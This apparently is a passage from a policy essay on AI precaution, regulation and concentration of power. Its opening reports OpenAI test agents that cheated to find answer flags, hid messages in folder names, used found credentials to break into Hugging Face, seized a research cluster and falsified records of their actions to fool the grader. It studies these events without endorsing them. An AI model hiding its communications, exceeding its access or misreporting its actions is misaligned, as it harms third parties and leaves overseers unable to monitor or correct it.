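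By 8 July the agents had a new message board, which hid messages in folder names. On 10 July one of them found login credentials for Hugging Face on the internet, and the next day they were running commands on its servers. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's alarms went off only on 19 July, and by then the agents had also taken over one of OpenAI's research clusters.

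Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already found the flags by cheating, but thought the grading program would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

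Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' main aim was to learn how the grading worked, not to steal answers. Over 90% of those active on the message board during the attack quickly joined it, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others.

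The agents also learned to falsify records of their actions to fool the grading program. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained false entries, all of them minor. The investigation lasted only six working days and mostly covered 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could also remove confidential information, though the investigators report no important removals beyond those they mention.

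### What each side makes of the break-in

Supporters of early rules saw this as the warning they had been expecting. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, told Fortune (2026) that it should be a wake-up call about losing control of AI. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that companies should regularly run safety tests on the best models they use internally. US officials had begun to expect these tests before a company releases a model, but the model most responsible for the break-in was never meant for release. Toner also points out that the public knows about the break-in only because the two companies chose to disclose it.

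More testing would not have been enough, because the agents escaped during a test. A rule that required companies to run dangerous tests but not to contain the agents could cause more break-ins. The strongest case here is for rules on containment, monitoring and reporting.

Kate Klonick, a law professor, reaches a similar conclusion from a much more sceptical starting point. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) sees an ordinary company that turned off its safeguards, set up its containment badly and then described the failure in a way that advertised its product. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress introduced a bill requiring large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. Klonick thinks such a rule addresses the wrong problem and would be hard to undo, like the rules that filled the web with cookie notices. She prefers compulsory incident reports,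 independent audits and liability for harm to third parties.

Others think the break-in shows that safeguards can be dangerous. When Hugging Face asked leading commercial models to help it investigate, their safety filters blocked the requests, and it had to use an open Chinese model instead. Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for CEPA, concludes that premature regulation would leave defenders worse equipped than attackers. In OpenAI's first statement about the break-in (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, also called for giving every defender broad access to AI. The blocked requests are a good reason to exempt trusted defenders from the filters, as OpenAI then did for Hugging Face, but a weaker reason to oppose regulation. Companies had chosen the filters themselves, and a rule about containing agents would not have blocked anyone's defence.

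The incident also gives some support to Thierer's argument from trial and error. The damage was limited, Hugging Face stopped the attack, and OpenAI delayed training runs, tightened its security and published what it had learned. No forecaster had predicted a message board made of folder names. But OpenAI had missed two earlier chances to learn, in late May and early July, and the agents had begun to corrupt the records people would need to learn from the next failure.

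The break-in should also lead anyone who thought the middle steps in Castro's chain of five unlikely to consider them more likely. Agents obtained access that nobody had given them, and OpenAI did not detect them for 11 days after they rebuilt their message board. Both happened outside a controlled setting, to a company that had not agreed to take part. The break-in provides much less evidence about the last step, because the agents were pursuing a test score, not power over people, and they did not overcome every obstacle.

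## Whether precaution leads to centralised control

Rules on containment and incident reports would leave companies free to build more powerful AI. Stricter precautions would stop some of them. Critics object that this leads to *centralised control*, in which a small number of states, agencies or companies decide who may build or use the technology. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A restriction on a dangerous technology protects people only if nobody escapes it.
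2. Making sure that nobody escapes takes monitoring and a gatekeeper who decides who may have the technology.
3. The gatekeeper, and anyone the gatekeeper lets through, gains power over everyone else.
4. Concentrated power is itself a grave danger, and people may never be able to undo it.

If all four premises hold, a government that restricts AI as a precaution trades one possible catastrophe for another. Not regulating might then be the more cautious policy.

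Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) is an early statement of the argument. Howard, an AI researcher, was replying to a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and possibly licences for developing them. He thought such rules could create an imbalance of power severe enough to destroy society. This might happen if the state watched everyone, if licences protected the companies that already had them, or if a few organisations kept the strongest models to themselves.

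### Surveillance and the vulnerable world

Bostrom explained how precaution could require mass surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white or grey, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Suppose anyone could make an atomic bomb by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Sooner or later somebody would destroy a city, and other people would do the same.

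Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, police can't reliably stop crimes before they happen, no institution can make every state cooperate, and a few people would do terrible damage if they could. Bostrom describes an extreme remedy in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He doesn't recommend building this system, and he warns that surveillance could entrench a tyranny. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

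The remedy has to be extreme because so many people could do the harm. If one person in a million wanted to use such a weapon, police would have to stop 8,000 people. If they stopped each one with 99.9% reliability, they would have only about a one-in-3,000 chance of stopping them all. For a 90% chance, they could miss no more than one in 76,000. But if only five organisations could build the weapon, 98% reliability would give the same 90% chance.

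How much surveillance AI requires depends on how many people can build a dangerous system. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that training a new version of a leading model now costs billions of dollars. At that price, officials could watch a few companies and their data centres and leave everyone else alone.

This may not last. Howard notes that training a model of a given size gets cheaper over time, even as the largest models cost more. If the cost of reaching some dangerous capability halved every year, a $1 billion project would cost about $1 million after ten years. Howard also expects volunteers to be able to train models by linking their gaming computers over the internet. He quotes the AI policy expert Yo Shavit, who writes that fully enforcing limits through hardware would mean surveilling people's personal computers,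 which Shavit calls "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". A government might need something like Bostrom's tags to keep a capability from everyone forever, but it would not need them to delay the capability's spread by a few years.

### Licences that favour incumbents

Under a licensing system, officials mostly need to watch companies large enough to require a licence. Howard expects licences to concentrate power anyway. Newcomers would need permission to build a model as good as the best existing ones, and the board that granted permission might become the most powerful group in the world.

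Much of the recent criticism targets Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes regulating the most powerful models as the US regulates aeroplanes. Independent testers would check any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, or reverse its release.

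The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* presents this as *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. Its analogy is brand-name drug makers designing an approval process so expensive that no cheap generics could reach the market. In September Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gave his personal opinion that AI companies asking for regulation wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

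Amodei had already answered such charges in August. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that the effect of regulation depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down the leading AI companies.

Critics have good reason to be suspicious of rules that suit established companies, but such rules can still protect the public, so each has to be judged on its details. Suppose the required tests cost $20 million. They would add 1% to the cost of a $2 billion model and 20% to the cost of a $100 million one. A threshold that exempted the cheaper model would remove most of this disadvantage until the smaller company tried to build a model above it. Delay might hurt newcomers more than the cost of testing does, because an established company can sell its existing models while it waits for approval.

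The history of generic drugs suggests that a government can correct this. Until 1984, a company that wanted to sell a copy of a newer drug in the United States often had to repeat expensive clinical trials. Congress then let manufacturers rely on the original trials if they showed that their copy was equivalent, and generics now fill about nine in ten American prescriptions. An AI regulator could similarly publish its tests and pay for small companies to take them. The regulator might not want to, though, and Congress took more than 20 years to fix the problem for drugs.

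### Restricted access to the strongest models

Howard's central argument is that requiring a guarantee of safety could concentrate power among those who develop AI. Even if a general-purpose model passes its tests, nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee will therefore have to stop the public from using the model directly and allow them only a limited service, such as a chatbot. The company's own staff will still have the full model. They can retrain it, study how it works and use it to build a better one, so their advantage will grow. If AI becomes powerful enough, Howard thinks, the groups with full access could become more powerful than any state.

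He also argues that the restrictions won't work. A model is a file of numbers, which thieves can copy, and large companies and most governments could afford to train their own. This seems to conflict with his main fear, since a monopoly can't last if everyone can break it. Howard answers that the rich and the ruthless will get past the restrictions while ordinary people obey them. That could happen if models leaked slowly, but if they leaked quickly, many of the ordinary people he worries about would soon have them too.

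Later evidence counts against two of his other claims. He wrote that there was time to wait, citing an estimate that the chance of transformative AI by 2043 was below 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts now think that chance is far higher. He also argued that harm can come only from using a model, not from developing it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, before any customer had used them.

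However, the break-in also supports Howard's prediction that restricted access would leave the rest of society less able to defend itself, because the safety filters on commercial models hindered Hugging Face's defence.

Later writers have focused on the gap between closed models and open ones, which people can download and run on their own computers. Ben Brooks used to lead public policy for Stability AI, a company known for its open models. His *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) describes how OpenAI released an open model in August 2025 and a stronger closed one two days later. He fears that if this becomes the norm, it will lead to "digital feudalism", in which workers and small businesses rent essential tools from a handful of companies. With an open model, a hospital could look for hidden faults, adapt the model to its own needs and keep patients' records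 away from the developer. Developers had published more than 300,000 modified versions of three families of open models by then.

Konwinski objects that companies have started to act as governors of the technology. In 2026, for example, Anthropic had a policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. It dropped the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski thinks the real problem was that Anthropic assumed the decision was its to make.

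Governments can act as gatekeepers too. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic cut off everyone, including Americans. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter didn't give details of the danger. The company believed officials had learned that users could get around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Other public models could do the same.

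This is Anthropic's account of a dispute in which it had a lot to lose, and officials may have known more than they wrote. But the order shows how much power a gatekeeper can have. One letter, without published reasons, cut off a product that Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people could use. Anthropic still thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair process set by law.

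### Which precautions needed a gatekeeper

The second premise, that precaution takes monitoring and a gatekeeper, is true of some precautions and false of others.

| Precaution | Who enforces it | Does it need a central gatekeeper? |
|---|---|---|
| **Drug licensing** | A regulator in each country or region | Yes, but the world has many |
| **Control of nuclear material** | Governments and international inspectors | Yes |
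| **The Asilomar limits on genetic engineering** | Scientists, then funders and local committees | Not at first, and only partly later |
| **Strict liability with insurance** | Courts and insurers | No |
| **Disclosure rules** | Companies, with an agency to check them | No |

A drug regulator decides what an entire country may buy. But it doesn't own the drugs, companies can challenge it in court, and another country may approve a drug that it rejects. It also doesn't have to stop every illegal pill, because a bad pill harms mainly the person who takes it. The first premise therefore fails for drugs, because the restriction protects most people even if some evade it.

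Nuclear material is the critics' best example. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Governments decide who may have them, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check most countries' declarations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises only five states as nuclear powers, so this precaution did create a privileged group. Five other states have built bombs anyway, although South Africa later dismantled its own. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The restrictions seem to have made the world safer even though some states escaped them, though military alliances and other factors also discouraged states from building bombs.

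For a while, biologists took precautions without a central authority controlling their research. In 1974 a group of them asked colleagues to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met the next year at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made these limits a condition of its funding, and local committees checked many of the experiments. The limits worked partly because few laboratories could do the research and most of them depended on public money. There are also few AI companies, but they depend on investors who want them to beat their competitors.

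Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. If it must also carry insurance, insurers have a reason to check its safety and charge more for danger. No official has to approve anything, but insurers might become gatekeepers, because a company that none of them would cover couldn't operate. Liability can disperse power or concentrate it, depending on who has to pay. Howard would place most of the responsibility on the person who misuses a model. Brooks warns that making developers pay for other people's misuse would discourage open models, because their developers can't control what others do with them.

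Disclosure rules need the least central power, since an agency can collect safety reports without deciding who may build AI. But neither disclosure nor liability stops a company that is willing to take the risk. The objection that precaution centralises control is therefore weak against most precautions, but strong where a single developer could cause a worldwide disaster that no payment could compensate for, because then somebody must be able to refuse permission in advance.

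### The antitrust suit over a slowdown

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for something closer to Asilomar. On the 12th, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued on behalf of subscribers across the United States. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they accuse the four companies of an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable.

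The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down. Their lead lawyer said that AI could kill everyone if "private self-serving agreements" controlled its safety. So the suit is partly about who should decide whether to slow down, and people can support it without thinking AI is safe.

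The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement. Public statements of support on the same day are suggestive, but companies can hold the same opinion without promising each other anything. Rivals may even hold each other to a safe pace without an agreement, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Such restraint may be easier to defend in court than a negotiated speed limit, but it is also more fragile.

An agreement between competitors may break antitrust law even if it is well intended. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this ruling arguably prevents judges from weighing safety against lost competition. Another recalls "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive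 standards" in the name of safety. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but wanted the antitrust agencies to explain what they would allow.

Such guidance could distinguish between kinds of cooperation. Two companies that share a method for detecting a dangerous model don't obviously harm their customers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) considers how US policy could allow joint testing and shared information while keeping the core of competition law. An article in Lawfare points out that the mere possibility of enforcement can deter cautious companies from cooperating, and suggests copying an existing exemption for cybersecurity information. An agreement on how fast to develop new models is much harder to fit into these proposals, because it limits what the companies compete to sell.

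Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety conversations. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied that companies didn't need to wait for one. The Republican senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would grant an exemption, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. If the government will neither set a pace nor let the companies agree on one, each company can only slow down alone and risk falling behind. The drawback of keeping power dispersed in this way is that nobody can coordinate a pause that every company might prefer.

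### Power that concentrates without rules

Defenders of regulation reply that AI is already concentrating power. Konwinski, who opposes restricted access, says universities can hardly use the most advanced systems, although those systems rest on university research. Brooks concedes that if progress depends mainly on more computing power, only a few rich companies will be able to build the best models. Angelo (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* that Amodei is uncomfortable with how suddenly, and almost by accident, power has become concentrated in the industry.

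Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over*, a blog post from July 2026, accepts that more computing power will produce more intelligent systems, but argues that legislatures and the public can still choose who controls them. The post is sceptical of safety as a reason for central control, because governments have often used real threats to take away more freedom than the threats justified. Its example is the McCarthy period in the United States, when there really were many Soviet spies.

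Given this reply, critics of regulation can't count all the power of the leading companies against precaution, only the additional power that a rule would give those companies. Some rules, such as a requirement to let outside researchers study the strongest models, would reduce the companies' power.

### Models that nobody can recall

A company can't take back a model it has published, because anyone may have a copy. Brooks admits that this is a problem, and that users can sometimes remove an open model's safeguards with "trivial ease". Keeping a model closed for a while therefore has option value if researchers might soon discover a danger in it, since the company can still publish it later.

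Brooks wrote in August 2025 that even the best models offered bad actors only negligible advantages, but that is no longer a safe assumption. Amodei says that Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic developed in 2026, showed that AI poses real risks to cybersecurity. Asawa and Gonzalez, two computer scientists who favour open research, also take this danger seriously. They point out in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (June 2026) that nobody can enforce safeguards on an open model once it is widely available. Weaker open models would avoid the danger but leave the leading companies as powerful as before.

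The option to open a model later is valuable only if somebody will use it, and a company that profits from secrecy has a reason to keep finding new dangers that justify waiting. A law could require the company to publish the model by a deadline unless it convinces a court that publishing it would be dangerous. Even then, if AI improves quickly, the company might have a much better model by the time the public gets the old one.

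### Dividing the gatekeeper's power

The third premise, that the gatekeeper gains power over everyone else, also depends on how a government designs the rule. The agency that certifies American aeroplanes can ground an airline but has little influence outside aviation. An AI licensing board could affect nearly every industry, so it would need tighter limits. Amodei wants the gatekeeper to be able to block models only over the four dangers, with protections against political favouritism. The tests could come from a government agency or several government-authorised private organisations.

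Several testers can be more accurate than one and harder to corrupt. Suppose that each of three testers passes 10% of dangerous models and fails 10% of safe ones, and that their errors are independent. If a model needs two passes out of three, both error rates fall to 2.8%. If it needs all three, only 0.1% of dangerous models pass, but 27% of safe ones fail. Buying a pass under the majority rule would mean corrupting at least two testers. These benefits shrink if the testers all use the same methods or depend on the same companies for their income.

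Asawa and Gonzalez think existing outside tests are not independent enough, because the companies decide who gets access, what testers may study and how much they may publish. Evaluators who work inside the companies might see more, but their independence would also need protection. Asawa and Gonzalez want permanent research institutions, funded by governments, industry and philanthropists, that can work on the most advanced systems and advise officials. Konwinski proposes a shared research centre with its own large supply of computing power. Asawa and Gonzalez note that nuclear weapons programmes were secret, but enough independent scientists understood the physics to warn the public and challenge the government. Fewer and fewer people outside the companies understand the best AI systems well enough to do that.

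Courts provide another check, though they are slow. A law that required written reasons and a quick appeal would have let Anthropic challenge the June order on its merits. Several countries could also share control of an international restriction, so that no single government could use it against the others. But if each had a veto, they might fail to act on a real danger, and countries that agreed too easily would again act as a single gatekeeper.

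### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes a precaution designed to disperse power. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he calls it *d/acc*, where "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic, and "acc" stands for acceleration. He argues that society should speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, and prefer those that people can use without trusting a central authority. His examples include cleaner indoor air, vaccines, secure software and tools that help people judge what is true.

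Defensive technology is an alternative answer to Bostrom's black balls. Suppose a terrorist releases a virus and each infected person infects three others. If better air filters and masks prevent 70% of infections, each person infects 0.9 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. The defence works no matter who released the virus, so nobody has to monitor 8,000 potential attackers.

Not every danger has a defence like this. Some defensive tools also help attackers, and the two uses can be hard to tell apart. In the case of the June order, Anthropic says that defenders use models every day for the kind of task that alarmed officials. Defences also take years to build and install, while an attacker may need only one new weapon. Cleaner air would not restrain an AI system that had escaped human control.

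Buterin accepts that defence may not be enough. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025) he favours stronger liability rules first. If those are insufficient, he suggests a way to reduce the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two during a critical period. Large-scale AI chips would need a fresh approval each week from three international bodies. Each approval would apply to every chip or to none, so the bodies could not switch off one country's chips while leaving their allies' chips running.

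The design would still give the three bodies enormous power, but not the power to favour some parties over others, which makes most gatekeepers dangerous. It would fail if one chip maker refused to take part, so states would have to monitor the chip makers, though not everyone who owns a computer.

### Precaution against concentrated power

The precautionary principle applies to the fourth premise as well. The white paper that Howard criticised says uncertainty about the best way to regulate "should not impede immediate action", which closely resembles the Rio Declaration. Howard replies with the doctors' rule of doing no harm, and asks legislators to be extremely careful before they pass rules whose effects may be impossible to undo. Both sides appeal to precaution, the white paper against AI and Howard against the people who would control it.

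Steel's version of the principle asks only for a plausible mechanism of harm, and Amodei describes one for tyranny. Human soldiers sometimes refuse unlawful orders, but a government with a fully automated army of drones wouldn't need their consent, and AI could also work out the private details of every citizen's life. A ruler with both might be impossible to remove. The principle therefore counts against both leaving AI unregulated and centralising control of it, and doesn't decide between them, which is a version of Sunstein's paralysis objection.

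Opponents of centralised control sometimes avoid this result by demanding more evidence from the other side. Brooks wants confident evidence of harm before a government restricts open models, but his own warning about digital feudalism is also a forecast. He could reply that freedom should be the default and that anyone who wants to restrict it must prove their case. That is a reasonable political principle, but it assigns the burden of proof without showing that centralised control is more dangerous than open models.

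Officials can reduce the conflict by starting with measures that lower one danger without raising the other much, such as containment, incident reports and better defences. If these aren't enough, they have to compare the dangers. A restriction is worthwhile, leaving aside its other costs and benefits, when

fall in the chance of an AI catastrophe × how bad it would be > rise in the chance of a lasting tyranny × how bad that would be

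Suppose a licensing system would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 6%, and a lasting tyranny would be half as bad as that catastrophe. The system is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of tyranny by less than 8 percentage points. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones.

The comparison also depends on what would happen without the restriction. If the chance of tyranny would be 9% with licensing and close to zero without it, licensing fails the test. But if the cost of computing power has already concentrated AI so much that the chance would be 5% even without licensing, licensing adds only 4 points and passes. Two people could therefore agree on how dangerous AI is, how bad tyranny would be and how likely it is under licensing, and still disagree about licensing because they differ on how likely tyranny would be in an unregulated market.

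## Precaution in AI law and in proposals to slow development

Legislators have so far mostly chosen precautions that give a gatekeeper little new power, such as testing, disclosure and incident reports. These laws address one kind of inaction, which is not regulating. But since September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies have called for limits on how fast they build, and some of their critics want them to stop altogether. A pause or a ban would cause another kind of inaction, which is not building.

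### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Much of the EU's AI Act is precautionary, because its rules apply before anyone has shown that a particular system does harm. The Act bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, and classes others as high-risk, including recruitment, credit checks and medical devices. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, a company must assess its dangers and show that the system meets the Act's requirements. This gives the producer part of the burden of proof, as European law already does for medicines.

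General-purpose models have separate rules. If a developer trains a model using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must test it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply without evidence that the model is dangerous, although the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Act doesn't forbid such models, so it is much closer to the weak form of the precautionary principle than to the strong one.

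A company can show that it complies by following the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. According to Winter and Bullock, the two main documents it has to write are a framework for dealing with the risks and a report on how each model complies with that framework. The company must also decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and not go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. Because each company proposes its own level, two developers with different tolerances for risk could both follow the Code and reach opposite decisions about similar models.

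The Code explicitly invokes the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that scientists don't yet have the data to assess fully. According to Winter and Bullock, the Code means the EU's usual version of the principle, which weighs the costs of regulating against the costs of failing to regulate. This is essentially the Commission's version from 2000, and it avoids the paralysis that Sunstein described. But it gives little guidance to people who can't estimate either cost. Winter and Bullock, who oppose strict rules for now, think a principle of this kind may be compatible with their own approach.

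In July 2026 the EU postponed part of the AI Act through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and law enforcement, will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The law firm Cobalt says the EU postponed the duties because the technical standards and official guidelines were not ready.

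The Omnibus also made some of the law stricter. The Slovenian regulator AKOS lists two new bans, on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026. The EU's AI Office gained a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and the duties for general-purpose models, in force since August 2025, stayed in place. The postponement therefore has little effect on catastrophic risk. It exposes people to possible harm from faulty hiring or credit systems for an extra 16 months.

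The delay also supports a common complaint about early rules. In 2024 legislators set a deadline for duties that companies would need standards to carry out, and two years later the standards were still unfinished. Deadlines are fairly easy to move, but Winter and Bullock point out that while officials can update many of the Act's details, they cannot update its decision to regulate models instead of the companies that make them. Because the Act regulates models, it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one, with all the duties that follow.

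### State laws and a duty under international law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require leading developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Winter and Bullock note that the companies were already publishing similar documents voluntarily, and that the state laws require much less detail than the EU's Code. Developers must also report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits that ban.

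These laws are precautionary only in a very weak sense. They make companies produce information that could reduce uncertainty about AI's dangers, but they don't restrict AI because of those uncertain dangers. They burden companies little if AI proves safe. If it proves dangerous, they may give officials earlier warning, but they don't give them the power to stop a model. Officials may also miss some warnings, because SB 53 protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks only if dealing with such risks is part of their job. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger might not qualify.

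The 2025 paper *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that states already have a duty to go further. Human rights law obliges them to protect life, including from foreseeable threats that private companies create. The paper treats the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, so a state can't excuse itself by pointing to scientific uncertainty. It concludes that states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, since extinction would kill everyone. The weakest step is the claim about the precautionary principle, because lawyers still dispute its legal status, which the World Trade Organization's appeal judges declined to settle in 1998. In addition, China has signed but never ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights, which contains the right to life. Even if the duty exists, it doesn't specify how strict regulation must be, and a government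 could claim that a disclosure law was enough.

### Five proposals from lightest to strictest

The next table compares five proposals for the most powerful AI. The last column gives the price of a false alarm.

| Proposal | What it restricts | What triggers it | Who enforces it | Cost if AI proves safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Radical optionality** | Very little at first | Reporting starts now, and stricter rules wait for a clear need | Government agencies | Public money and some paperwork |
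| **Pacing** | Using new models to build better ones, and training or releasing unsafe models | A much more capable model, or inadequate safeguards | Outside evaluators now, and the government if there is a law | Months of delay, perhaps more |
| **Capability limits** | How far AI may exceed human ability | Each new threshold | Not specified | Anything that needs AI beyond the current limit |
| **Pause** | AI research and development | Starts as soon as possible | The US government, then an international agreement | Possibly many years of delay |
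| **Ban** | Building superintelligence | Starts as soon as possible | States, under national laws or a treaty | Whatever only superintelligence could provide, perhaps forever |

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid strict rules for now and prepare to regulate well later. Agencies would collect safety reports, test models, hire experts and share information with allies. They would also protect whistleblowers and help companies guard their models against theft. Later, auditors would check that companies were following their own safety plans.

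Winter and Bullock argue explicitly from option value. They write of "maximizing optionality" and want binding decisions made "under as little uncertainty as possible". Their approach preserves the option to regulate later, but unlike the economic models of waiting, it lets companies keep building while the government holds back its rules. That option is worth little if AI becomes dangerous faster than officials can respond, so they want preparation to begin years in advance.

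They apply the same reasoning to the dispute over state laws. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure that would have blocked most state AI laws for years. Congress can override state laws at any time, but a broad block would be hard to undo because Congress passes few bills (27 became law in 2023). Since the block is harder to reverse, it makes sense to put it off at least until Congress has decided what should replace the state laws.

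Winter and Bullock also warn against writing technical thresholds into statutes. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have updated the threshold faster than the legislature, but unelected officials would then have decided whom the law covered.

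The claim that this approach would have a negligible effect on innovation is convincing for reporting requirements. Winter and Bullock estimate that a rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. The companies asked for changes to the details but didn't object to the basic idea.

The claim is less convincing for security. Winter and Bullock favour voluntary standards to protect models from foreign spies, but effective protection can take time. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights (the numbers that make up a model) and to improve alignment. If a government made comparable security compulsory, companies could face similar delays.

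Winter and Bullock concede that officials might also misuse a greater ability to regulate, and they rely on elected politicians to oversee them. Two months after their essay came out, a US government letter led Anthropic to cut off access to its two strongest models. The case supports their critics by showing how abruptly a government may act. It also supports Winter and Bullock's argument, since officials who understood the models better might have written a narrower order.

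Winter and Bullock defend almost unlimited public spending by arguing that even a 5% chance of some positive effect would justify the cost "a thousand times over". That depends on the size of the effect. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, or eight to nine years of world output. A $1 billion programme with a 5% chance of working would break even if success reduced the chance of catastrophe by 0.002 percentage points. To repay its cost a thousand times over, it would have to reduce that chance by 2 points. The break-even threshold is low enough to be a good reason to spend generously on expertise, but a 2-point reduction is a lot to expect of any single programme.

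The same arithmetic could also justify giving up some innovation if doing so made a catastrophe noticeably less likely. Winter and Bullock resist this conclusion because AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, and because authoritarian states would continue their research. They prefer the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. But they accept that nuclear weapons needed regulation, and the dispute is about when AI becomes more like nuclear weapons than like the internet.

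That leaves the trigger vague, because governments are supposed to become stricter once the need is clear, and experts may still disagree about whether it is. Winter and Bullock mention a partial solution, *if-then commitments*, in which legislators write rules in advance that take effect only after a specified event. For example, a law could require a company to suspend training if its agents broke out of containment. But legislators would have to choose the event before they knew which warning signs would matter most.

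### Pacing the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the need for stricter measures is already clear. He wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. Two developments persuaded him. First, AI was increasingly helping to build its next generation (*recursive self-improvement*), and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. Second, a swarm of agents attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

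His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives evaluators from an outside group, such as METR, roughly the access that its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

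Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. The second is legally risky, as the chatbot subscribers' antitrust suit soon showed.

When people proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought researchers would have had no good use for the time. Models then could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying them would have revealed little about how to control models that can. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two of this work, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger. Although he doesn't use the term, this can be read as option-value reasoning, since waiting is worthwhile only if people learn enough in the meantime.

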